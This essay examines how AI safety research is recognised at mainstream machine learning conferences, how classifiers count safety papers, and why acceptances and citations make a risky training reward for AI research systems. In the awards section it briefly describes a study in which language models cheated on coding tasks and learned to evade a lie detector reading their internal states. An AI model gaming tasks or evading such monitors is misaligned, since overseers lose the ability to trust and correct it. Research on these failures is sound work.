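# Recognition of AI Safety Research at Mainstream Machine Learning Venues, and What It Would Teach an AI Researcher

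## How machine learning papers gain recognition, and why it could become a reward

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples or trial and error, whereas older software followed rules that a person wrote. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences. The large, general ones are ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI for machine learning as a whole, and ACL, EMNLP and NAACL for processing human language. Recognition means acceptance at a venue, the reviewers' scores, sometimes an award, and citations in later papers.

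Research on AI safety makes up a small but growing share of what mainstream machine learning conferences publish, and its researchers and funders want to know whether it fares as well there as other work. The answer now also matters because developers have begun to train AI systems to propose research. This training needs a numerical measure of research quality, and acceptances and citations are already available. A system trained on them would learn to favour and neglect the same work as the venues.

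### One paper's way through a conference

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is the easiest to study because it publishes reviews, scores and decisions even for papers it rejects. An example is a paper on detecting deception in language models (the systems behind chatbots), submitted to the 2026 conference.

The authors upload their paper on deception detectors in September 2025 and pick a primary area from a fixed list. ICLR's *Call for Papers* includes safety only within "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", and has a separate area for interpreting what models have learned. The paper could go under either. The choice affects who reviews it. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers on different topics go to pools of reviewers that only partly overlap.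 Because of how the areas are divided, anyone who counts safety papers by area label will also include work on fairness and miss some work on safety.

The organisers first reject submissions that break the rules, which is called desk rejection. The rest go to reviewers, who are mostly other researchers in the field. ICLR assigned three reviewers to each paper automatically and told the area chair, the researcher who handles a batch of papers, to add a fourth. Reviewers and authors don't see each other's names. ICLR asks reviewers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work adds valuable knowledge for the community. A paper does not have to beat the best earlier result. Each reviewer gives an overall rating from 1 to 10, the authors reply, and the reviewers may then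 revise their ratings.

The area chair weighs all this and writes a meta-review that recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair, who oversees about fifteen area chairs, checks that they apply a similar standard, and the two settle hard cases with the program chairs who run the conference. Scores inform the decision but don't determine it. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* tells area chairs that their judgement in weighing reviews "largely determines our program", though NeurIPS also tells reviewers that chairs seldom overrule a unanimous panel. Xu and colleagues studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that chairs accepted 5.3% of papers with a mean score near 4.0, 29.6% of those near 5.0 and 73.5% of those near 6.0. Papers with scores in the middle of the scale can therefore go either way, and part of what decides the outcome varies with the topic.

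According to ICLR's retrospective, the 2026 conference received 19,525 valid submissions, accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408, while authors withdrew 5,042. ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4% of all submissions, but the rate would be 38.9% if it counted only papers that received a decision. Authors often withdraw papers that were likely to be rejected. In Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026), withdrawn papers had a mean score of 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected ones. Comparisons between topics therefore depend on how withdrawals are counted, and two studies that count them differently will report different rates for the same papers.

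The 2026 round was also unusual because, midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the review site and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR restored the scores from before the authors' replies and gave every paper a new area chair. It later found that decisions had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, but a careful analyst would still check that a result for 2026 holds in other years.

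Most accepted papers get a poster, which the authors stand beside and explain. A few get a talk, called an oral; ICLR (2026) lists 224. Orals had a mean score of 6.39 and posters 5.35, but the scores overlapped widely. One poster averaged 2.5, and one rejected paper averaged 7.0.

A much smaller group of people decides awards. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a committee of twelve narrowed 36 candidates to a shortlist of five and then honoured three. Area chairs had nominated 20 of the candidates and 17 had qualified through very high review scores, with only one paper on both lists, so area chairs and reviewers were evidently picking out different things. The committee calls the process subjective. There are too few winners to support statistics about any one topic, but awards do show what a group of senior researchers will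 praise.

Citations come last and accumulate for years. A rejected paper can still be cited if its authors post it on a public preprint server, but many never do. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, of which 77.1% could be matched to a record in Semantic Scholar, a citation database. The rest were largely rejected papers that had not been posted elsewhere, and for those papers rejection very probably ended any chance of citations. Citations can also lead to an award ten years later. ICML used citations and scholarly reputation to draw up the shortlist for its 2026 Test of Time prize, for papers from its 2016 conference.

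### What safety research looks like on the page

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, though other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. Aligning a system means making it pursue what its developers and users intend. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe two prize-winners that use different kinds of evidence. For *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues trained language models on coding tasks where cheating was possible, with a lie detector reading the models' internal states, and recorded when the models stayed honest, cheated openly or learned to evade the detector. This is close to benchmark work, in which a program computes the score that serves as evidence, although the paper also includes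 proofs. Ball and Hackemann's winning paper is conceptual. It argues that a censor could also use the methods that researchers develop to keep AI systems harmless, and it supports this with real cases, but no test score could settle whether it is right. Silva finds that 94% of published safety papers rely on automated metrics, so conceptual papers are much less common.

### Rewards, reward models and proxies

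Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces several answers to a task, and a procedure gives each one a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of repetitions, the model gets good at whatever the reward measures.

For mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute. A program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. No such program exists for a task like "be helpful", so developers show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward for the first model. People judge only a limited sample, but the reward model can score as many answers as training requires. It also reproduces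 people's mistakes, and adds some of its own when the first model writes something unlike anything the people saw.

Research falls between the two cases. ICLR's program chairs, explaining their submission rules for 2027, divide the judgement of a paper into correctness, which is mostly objective though often laborious to verify, and significance, which they call "entirely subjective". Automatic checks can cover some of correctness. The chairs also complain that current AI systems, even when correct, seem to have poor taste in research questions, and no automatic check exists for taste. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turned to citations because human annotation is expensive and rewards that a program can verify, which suit mathematics and code, are hard to apply to open-ended research ideas.

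A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one actually wants. The case for using one seems stronger in alignment than in capabilities research, which aims to make models better at tasks. A capabilities team with a new method for training models to solve mathematics problems can train a model, run a standard test and see within a week whether the score went up. The test may be flawed, but it bears directly on whether the method works.

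Now suppose another team proposes a way for people to supervise an AI system that understands its work better than they do. The team can test a stand-in today, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one, but no present experiment settles whether the result carries over to systems far more capable than their supervisors. Similarly, a deception detector's perfect record on today's models shows little if none of them had reason to evade it. A reader can verify every line of a proof about ideal agents and still not know whether its assumptions will hold for any machine that someone builds. In cases like these the decisive evidence comes late, and some of it would be the accident that the research was meant to prevent.

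Alignment research tends to be harder to check quickly than capabilities research, but the difference is one of degree. Some alignment work can be checked quickly. For example, researchers can test a defence against prompts that trick a model into harmful answers by counting how many still succeed. Many ideas in capabilities research also take years to prove useful. But a developer who wants an AI system to work on the alignment problems that lack a quick check will find no reward that measures success.

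Conference peer review offers an AI developer a very large record of experts judging research. ICLR alone collected 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, and decisions followed about four months after submission. Reviewers judge conceptual papers as well as those with measured results, so the record appears to cover work that tests do not. The ICLR chairs say that a paper's true impact often becomes visible only after years, and that publication gives employers and funders a signal in the meantime. An AI developer would use the signal for much the same purpose. But a hiring committee consults it now and then, alongside other evidence, whereas a training algorithm pushes a model towards it at every step, even when recognition differs from real worth.

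### Recognition as a chain

How far they come apart for a given kind of safety work depends on where that work loses recognition. Before it has any citations, someone has to write it up and submit it, a conference usually has to accept it, and other authors have to take notice. For one kind of work, let *s* be the chance that a possible project gets as far as submission, *a* the chance that a conference accepts it once submitted, and *c* the average number of citations to an accepted paper. Leaving rejected papers aside, the expected citations per possible project are

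*s* × *a* × *c*.

If rejected papers earn *c*′ citations on average, the full expression is *s* × [*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *c*′]. The second term is small when authors abandon rejected papers and can be large when they post them online.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row starts from 200 possible projects.

| Kind of work | Submitted | Accepted | Citations per accepted paper | Total citations |
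|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Seldom submitted | 20 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Seldom accepted | 100 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Seldom cited | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |

Three kinds of work each end with a fifth of the citations that ordinary work gets, but for different reasons, so citation counts alone cannot distinguish them. The number of accepted papers identifies the seldom-cited work, which has as many as ordinary work, but the other two kinds have six each. The number of submissions separates those two. Reviewers accepted 30% of the seldom-submitted work, the same rate as for ordinary work, and rejected 94% of the seldom-accepted work.

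A reward based on recognition would teach different things depending on why a kind of work gets little recognition. A reward model trained to predict acceptance would have no reason to penalise work that is seldom submitted, though with only 20 examples it may predict badly. It would heavily penalise work that is seldom accepted, but not work that is accepted and then seldom cited. A model trained on citations per accepted paper would heavily penalise the seldom-cited work but not the seldom-accepted work. Many of the reasons people don't submit, such as a thesis deadline or the fear of a wasted year, also don't apply to an AI system that can write papers with little effort, so a low *s* among human researchers need not hold it back at all.

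In practice the links affect one another. Authors who expect hostile reviews may never submit, or may first recast an argument as an experiment, leaving the submissions with the best prospects. The acceptance rate can therefore look healthy even when a lot of work has been discouraged. *s* is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody records the papers that people decided not to write.

Sometimes the links can be observed separately. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. Among submissions that reached full review, the conference accepted these at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, which is a difference in *a*. For 2027, ICLR allows an author at most one such submission, which will lower *s*. The proceedings could then include fewer of these papers even if reviewers were no harsher.

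There is less information about most kinds of safety work. Silva's collection of accepted papers includes roughly six safety papers from 2020 and eight from 2025 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make choices, judging by the percentages reported. The subject's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over that period because the total number of safety papers grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.5% of 6,946 accepted papers to 6.4% of 20,160. Perhaps few newcomers took up agent foundations, or they sent their work to other outlets, or reviewers rejected it. The collection can't show which, because it includes only accepted papers.

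## Deciding which papers count as safety research

No conference keeps a list of its safety papers, so anyone who wants to know how those papers fare has to compile one. That means choosing which papers to search (the corpus), what counts as safety (the definition), how to apply the definition to tens of thousands of papers (the classifier), and how to measure the classifier's error rate (the validation).

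How analysts define safety research can affect their results more than anything they do afterwards. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, labelled papers from many of the conferences that Silva later covered. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva put only 27% in the safety class. Silva classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The labels differed because the two studies used different definitions of safety, not because either contained a serious mistake.

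The corpora differ too. Silva kept only main-track papers, leaving out workshops, dataset and benchmark tracks, and the Findings volumes that language-processing conferences publish alongside their main proceedings. Roytburg and Miller included Findings and workshops and began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. Acceptance rates can't be calculated from either corpus because both leave out rejected papers.

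### Four definitions and how researchers apply them

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has the broadest definition. It covers research on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, including robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, monitoring and alignment with human values. ETO normally leaves out most work on privacy, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, and research agendas. Its rules of thumb also count against papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research. If conceptual safety work looks rare in ETO's labels, that rule is part of the reason.

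According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which match keywords, phrases or dates. They used the rules to label a larger set of articles and trained a statistical model on that set. This method is practical to run on a collection of more than 280 million articles.

Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. They gave every paper that matched a keyword to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told it to keep only papers whose main contribution was in AI safety or AI ethics. The prompt defines safety as the technical work of making advanced systems robust, reliable and true to their intended behaviour. It gives a method that makes language models produce less harmful content as an example to keep, and protection against ordinary cyberattacks as one to reject.

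Keywords are an imprecise way to identify safety papers. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "distributional shift", which is when a system meets data unlike its training data. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, had dropped "distributional shift" from their own list because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning.

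Silva deliberately defines safety more narrowly, to match the risks that trigger action under AI developers' own safety policies. A language model first sorted every paper into ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva told it to choose ethics or safety when unsure, because a later stage could remove a wrongly kept paper but not recover a lost one. This produced 3,172 safety candidates. A related model, given a longer prompt, then scored how central safety was to each candidate, with 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to others and 3 for the main goal. Silva dropped the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182.

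The motivation test excludes papers that mention harmlessness only in a closing sentence. But because the model had only titles and abstracts, the label also depends on how authors present their work. Papers whose authors played down safety to suit reviewers may therefore be left out, which is a problem for a study of recognition.

A tracker published in July 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model again classified papers from their titles and abstracts, using nearly the same four classes as Silva's. Each safety paper then received one of 17 subdomain labels and a score on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety. The score lets an analyst tighten or loosen the definition of safety research and check whether a finding still holds. The tracker doesn't score relevance to existential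 risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), because its makers found that language models judged this badly and that people sometimes disagreed with one another.

Instead of labelling papers one at a time, Toner and Acharya worked with clusters of papers that cite one another. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used their keywords, read titles to cut these to 13, and then discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of a sample of papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total. Clustering by citation finds relevant papers that use unexpected vocabulary, but every cluster also includes some irrelevant ones. The clusters can also change when the underlying map is updated, and one update had already replaced all eight by the time the study came out.

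### Where the borderline papers go

The definitions agree about a paper on deceptive language models. They part company over the four kinds of work in this table.

| Kind of paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of image classifiers | Safety | Safety, if a keyword matches | Reliability | Apparently mostly reliability |
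| Unlearning | Depends on its purpose | Depends on the paper's other keywords | Safety, if it limits what a model can do | No subdomain of its own |
| Interpretability | Safety | Safety | Mostly safety | Safety, but explainable AI counts as reliability |
| Social bias in language models | Safety | Ethics | Ethics, with exceptions | Ethics |

Researchers who study image robustness ask, for example, why changing a few pixels can make a classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. The largest cluster that Toner and Acharya found contained 4,406 papers, almost all on such deliberately altered inputs. Silva counts this work as safety research only when the target is a language model or an agent, to avoid counting ordinary gains in reliability as safety progress.

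*How much of ML research is about AI safety* includes adversarial robustness as a subdomain of safety, and it was the largest one in 2020–2022. But the tracker found only 105 safety papers of any kind among the 13,341 accepted in those years, so it can't have included much of the adversarial robustness work on images. A list that includes that work has many more papers in 2020, so safety research appears to grow more slowly.

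Unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something, may use the same method for safety as for privacy. Removing knowledge of how to make a pathogen limits a dangerous ability, and Silva has a group within safety for capability control and unlearning. Removing one person's medical record protects privacy, which Silva treats as ethics and ETO mostly leaves out. Roytburg and Miller don't have "unlearning" among their keywords, so they include such a paper only if it matches another phrase, perhaps "capability control" on the safety list or "copyright" on the ethics list.

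Silva classifies interpretability papers by the purpose of the explanation. General insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety, even when the model is a toy, while an explanation meant for someone affected by an automated decision counts as ethics. This rule has a big effect because interpretability accounts for 761 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. An analyst who considers much of that work basic science, only loosely connected to safety, would remove up to a third of these papers.

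ETO classifies research on social bias in language models as safety. The others classify it as ethics, although Silva counts a paper as safety if it treats bias mainly as a matter of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), harmlessness tests or guardrails.

### The boundary with AI ethics

AI ethics studies the harm that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. It overlaps with safety because both fields address opaque models and weak human oversight. Roytburg and Miller examined whether the same people work in both. They scored each paper by the proportion of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, scored authors in the same way, and linked authors who had written together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Such same-type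 links made up 73.5% of all links involving a safety author and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author.

The division seems real, but the 83% figure needs careful reading. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation includes only authors on one side or the other. In that case random labels would produce about 50%, so 83% is a strong tendency. But that calculation would leave out authors with mixed scores, who were 51% of those with two or more papers.

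The other results are weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two communities, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is just 15.0%, so ethics researchers are about as far from one another as from safety researchers.

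If different people write safety and ethics papers, different people probably review them too. Combining the papers would then average over two groups of reviewers, so it is better to label both kinds and report them separately.

Silva argues that separating safety from ethics is itself harmful. Papers have shown that methods for making language models less toxic harm speakers of African American English, and the literature classes these papers as ethics, although the harm comes from a safety technique. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Silva admits that the study's own rules class most research on bias as ethics, and therefore recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. Whether or not Silva's wider argument about the field's history is right, a list of safety papers can omit useful research showing that a safety method backfires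 if each paper gets only one label. Allowing a second label would keep those papers on the list.

### How well the labels hold up

A classifier's precision is the percentage of the papers it flags that are safety papers, and its recall is the percentage of safety papers that it flags. ETO reports precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8%, measured against its staff's labels. When other researchers relabelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label 75% of the time, so it is hard to say how many of the classifier's apparent errors are real.

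Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand. The keywords caught 90.67% of the safety papers but wrongly flagged 41.3% of papers as safety, so a language model was needed as a second step. The 90.67% is probably too high, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The 41.3% must be lower for ordinary conference papers, since the safety and ethics keywords together matched only about 12% of the full corpus.

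Two people then reviewed 120 of the language model's decisions to check its work. The paper gives their agreement with each other as a Cohen's kappa of .925, on 111 examples. But 111 out of 120 is exactly 0.925, so this looks like the raw agreement rate, on which a high score is easier to get than on kappa. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check can't reveal safety papers that the keywords missed.

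Kappa corrects agreement for luck. If two raters agree on a proportion *p* of papers, and would agree on a proportion *e* by luck given how often each answers yes, then

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Silva ran a second language model from a different developer, Gemma 4, on samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first screen, with a kappa of 0.89. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more than luck would produce, and 1 means they always agree. On the motivation test they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46.

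The study's model had passed 77% of papers, and the kappa of 0.46 implies that Gemma passed about 91%. Two raters answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09, or about 72% of papers. With an observed agreement of 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46.

Silva also reports Gwet's AC1, which was 0.79. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates agreement by luck as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two pass rates. Here *q* is 0.84, so the estimate is 0.27, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.79. When nearly every paper gets the same answer, kappa's estimate of agreement by luck approaches 1, while AC1's approaches 0. Kappa can therefore be low even when two raters seldom disagree, which is why Silva prefers AC1 for this label.

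For the motivation test, though, kappa seems the more useful warning. The test is meant to remove papers, and the same arithmetic implies that Gemma removed little more than a third of the papers that the study's model removed. In almost all the disagreements, Gemma kept a paper that the study's model removed. Using Gemma instead would have made the combined list of safety and ethics papers about 18% longer.

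One author then read the title and abstract of every paper on which the models disagreed. The author sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases on the motivation test, but in only 12 of 30 at the first screen. In the other 18, the model had kept papers it should have dropped, which is the kind of mistake Silva had chosen to risk. Two language models given the same prompt probably share some mistakes, and this review could not catch those because it covered only disputed papers.

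*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports no error rates, but it publishes its prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so an analyst could estimate the error rates by checking a sample.

### What a small error rate does to a trend

Safety papers are scarce, so even a low rate of false alarms can swamp them. Let *t* be the true share of safety papers, *r* the proportion of them that the classifier finds, and *f* the proportion of other papers that it wrongly flags. The measured share is

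*m* = *r* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

Suppose that the true share rises from 0.5% to 6%, which is twelvefold growth, and that the classifier finds 90% of safety papers.

| Other papers wrongly flagged | Measured share at the start | Measured share at the end | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45% | 5.4% | 12-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.55% | 5.5% | 10-fold |
| 0.3% | 0.75% | 5.7% | 7.6-fold |
| 1% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 4.4-fold |

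Missing a tenth of safety papers lowers both shares by a tenth and doesn't change the growth rate. False positives add roughly the same amount to both shares, which hardly matters for a share of 6% but nearly triples a share of 0.5%. In a year with 6,946 accepted papers, as in Silva's corpus for 2020, the classifier in the bottom row would find 31 of 35 safety papers and add 69 that aren't about safety, so more than two thirds of its list would be wrong. Five years later, with 20,160 papers and a true share of 6%, about 15% of the same classifier's list would be wrong.

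The false-alarm rate *f* can't be much higher than the share measured in an early year with few safety papers, because false alarms count toward that share. Silva measured 0.5% for 2020 and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* measured 0.3% for 2019, so the bottom row is too pessimistic for both, at least in those years. But *f* may rise as more papers study chatbots, because more abstracts unrelated to safety will mention alignment or harmful outputs. That would inflate the measured growth.

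Published scores are a poor guide to *f*. ETO's scores imply that its classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-safety articles in its test set, where roughly 30% of articles were about safety. In a corpus with a true share of 2%, that rate would give a measured share above 14%. The real rate is surely lower, because ETO chose many of the test articles from places where safety research was likely to appear, and near misses are harder to classify than ordinary papers, but the test doesn't measure how much lower.

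If *r* and *f* are known, rearranging the formula gives the true share, *t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). This estimate is very sensitive to small errors in *f*. With a measured share of 1.4%, changing *f* from 0.8% to 1.2% lowers the estimate of *t* from about 0.7% to under 0.3%. Estimating an *f* of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 points requires hand-checking about 2,500 papers from outside the field.

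False alarms also make the differences between safety papers and other papers look smaller than they are. If safety papers earned 20% fewer citations than other papers, but only 31% of the papers on the list were about safety, as in the 2020 example, the measured gap would be about 6%, which is easy to mistake for no gap. The lists are shortest in the years when they are least reliable, so a person can read a hundred abstracts from 2020 in a day and remove the false alarms by hand.

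## Measuring safety's share of accepted papers

According to two counts, safety papers made up well under 1% of what the large conferences accepted in 2020 and more than 6% in 2025. The tracker of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, whose figures run into 2026, found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, or 4.2%. Silva found 2,182 among 69,290, or 3.1%, at ten conferences: the same three, AAAI, three on language processing and three small ones on AI ethics.

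| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Silva: safety papers | Silva: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% | 34 of 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% | 126 of 16,935 (2021 and 2022 together) | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 | 1.0% | see 2021 | see 2021 |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 of 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% | 580 of 14,513 | 4.0% |
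| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS doesn't meet until December, so growth was faster than the rise from 744 papers in 2025 to 999 in 2026 suggests. The tracker's makers found similar shares at all three conferences, which would put about 430 of the 2025 papers at ICLR and ICML. On that estimate, the number of safety papers at those two conferences more than doubled in a year.

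Silva found that AI ethics papers, by contrast, stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. Safety papers passed them in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by 1,255 to 836.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Both series change sharply between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled while the conferences grew by about 35%. Since then, the tracker's share has risen by roughly two percentage points a year.

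ICLR submissions are due the September before the conference, so researchers wrote some of the 2024 papers in the summer of 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Silva links the jump to the rise of safety institutions in 2023, and notes that work on attacking and constraining language models grew as companies released chatbots. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but neither study tests it.

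Some of the jump may come from a change in what counts as ordinary machine learning. The methods that teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests also teach it to be more helpful, and many more researchers began to work on them as chatbots spread. A list of ICML 2026 papers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, includes one on training language models to satisfy several conflicting preferences. Its authors gave it the keyword "AI Safety" but filed it under large language models, so whether it counts as safety research is a matter of judgement. ICML's own safety area includes a paper on detecting AI-generated images.

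The apparent growth also depends on how strictly one counts. Silva reports that the looser first screen gave a share 1.5 to 2 points above the final one in every year, and concludes that the trend doesn't depend on the screen's setting. That is right in percentage points, but the ratios differ. The looser count gives a 2020 share of 2.0% to 2.5%, so safety's share grew three- or fourfold by 2025, compared with thirteenfold on the strict count. A rise of about six percentage points in five years is a safer summary than either multiple.

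The two series never differ by more than 0.3 points in a year that both cover. This agreement shows that the procedure gives stable results, but the studies are not fully independent. Both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same classes. The three conferences in the tracker also supply 59% of Silva's corpus, and the two studies' totals of accepted papers at those conferences match exactly for 2020, 2022 and 2023. If DeepSeek models tend to mistake some kind of paper for safety research, both series probably contain the mistake.

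### Counts that come out differently

A third series points the other way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two ethics conferences. The term covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The number of these papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share of accepted papers at the four general conferences stayed at around 8%.

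Security and safety papers within that total rose 23%, from 521 in 2024 to 641 in 2025. By Silva's totals, the same six conferences accepted 36% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. Safety's share by keyword count therefore fell from about 4.4% to 4.0%, while the other two series gained about two percentage points.

The most likely reason is that the keywords cover a lot of older work. If ethics held steady and research on capable language models grew from almost nothing to 6%, responsible AI as a whole should have grown unless something else in it shrank. The obvious candidate is older research on the robustness of image classifiers and on explaining narrow models. Silva's safety class leaves that work out, whereas a keyword search for security or transparency would tend to pick it up. The two narrower series are therefore better measures of how much attention risks from advanced AI receive.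 The keyword series covers a broader field, where the subject matter seems to have changed more than the total.

Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 papers, 2.8% of their collection, as purely about safety and another 609 as a mixture of safety and ethics. The similarity between their 2.8% and Silva's 3.1% is largely a coincidence, because the two lists contain mostly different papers and Roytburg and Miller's omits NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, the year when safety papers were most common.

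An older figure of about 2% covers a much larger body of work. Semafor, a news site, reported in 2024 that ETO had found this share in research published up to 2022. The share was 5% among papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, and 1% for China. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update with data to the end of 2023, again gave about 2%, with around 45,000 safety articles published since 2018.

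The tracker counted 215 safety papers at its three conferences from 2019 to 2023. ETO's count of 45,000 is larger mostly because ETO defines safety much more broadly and its database covers AI articles of all kinds with English titles and abstracts. ETO's data stop just before the jump, so its 2% doesn't contradict the tracker's 8.3% or indicate the current share. ICLR and ICML publish only a small part of all AI research, so the 8.3% doesn't mean that safety now makes up a twelfth of it.

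Much safety research also never reaches a conference. The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* holds close to 4,000 papers, most of them from a public preprint server. Its maker started with about 350 known safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude keep those it was confident were about safety. The result is much larger than either conference count, even though the method misses most blog posts and favours papers close to the starting set. Some of the extra papers may reflect a different definition of safety research. The tracker's makers also warn that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of the field.

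### What the papers are about

Both studies assigned each safety paper one main subdomain, and most of the subdomain names appear in both studies' lists. The percentages below are shares of each study's safety papers.

| Subdomain | What its researchers do | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a trained model represents things and reaches its answers | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
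| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand hostile inputs | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | Build filters that block harmful requests and answers | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise systems more capable than they are | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
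| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities such as hacking | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | Watch models in use for bad behaviour | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | Develop the mathematics of ideal reasoners | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
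| Model organisms | Build models with a deliberate fault in order to study it | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All others | | 84 (3.6%) | 152 (7.0%) |

The first four rows account for 73% of the tracker's papers and 78% of Silva's. Both studies found almost no papers on control or model organisms at these conferences.

In between, they often disagree about the same subdomain. The largest gap is over attacks and defences. Silva has more than three times as many papers on red-teaming as on adversarial robustness, while the tracker has slightly more on robustness. Together, the two subdomains make up 25.1% of the tracker's papers and 25.2% of Silva's. A paper that presents a new way to trick a chatbot and a way to train the chatbot to resist it could go in either row, and the two classifiers evidently sorted such papers differently. It would be wise to merge these rows before comparing anything else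 about them, such as citations.

The studies also cover different years, which matters most for the newer subdomains. The tracker's makers say that dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception grew from essentially nothing, and 43% of the tracker's papers are from 2026. An extra year of growth probably explains some of the gap in those rows. Some of it also comes from differences in the lists of subdomains. Silva has a class for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, while the tracker has no such class and had to put those kinds of papers elsewhere.

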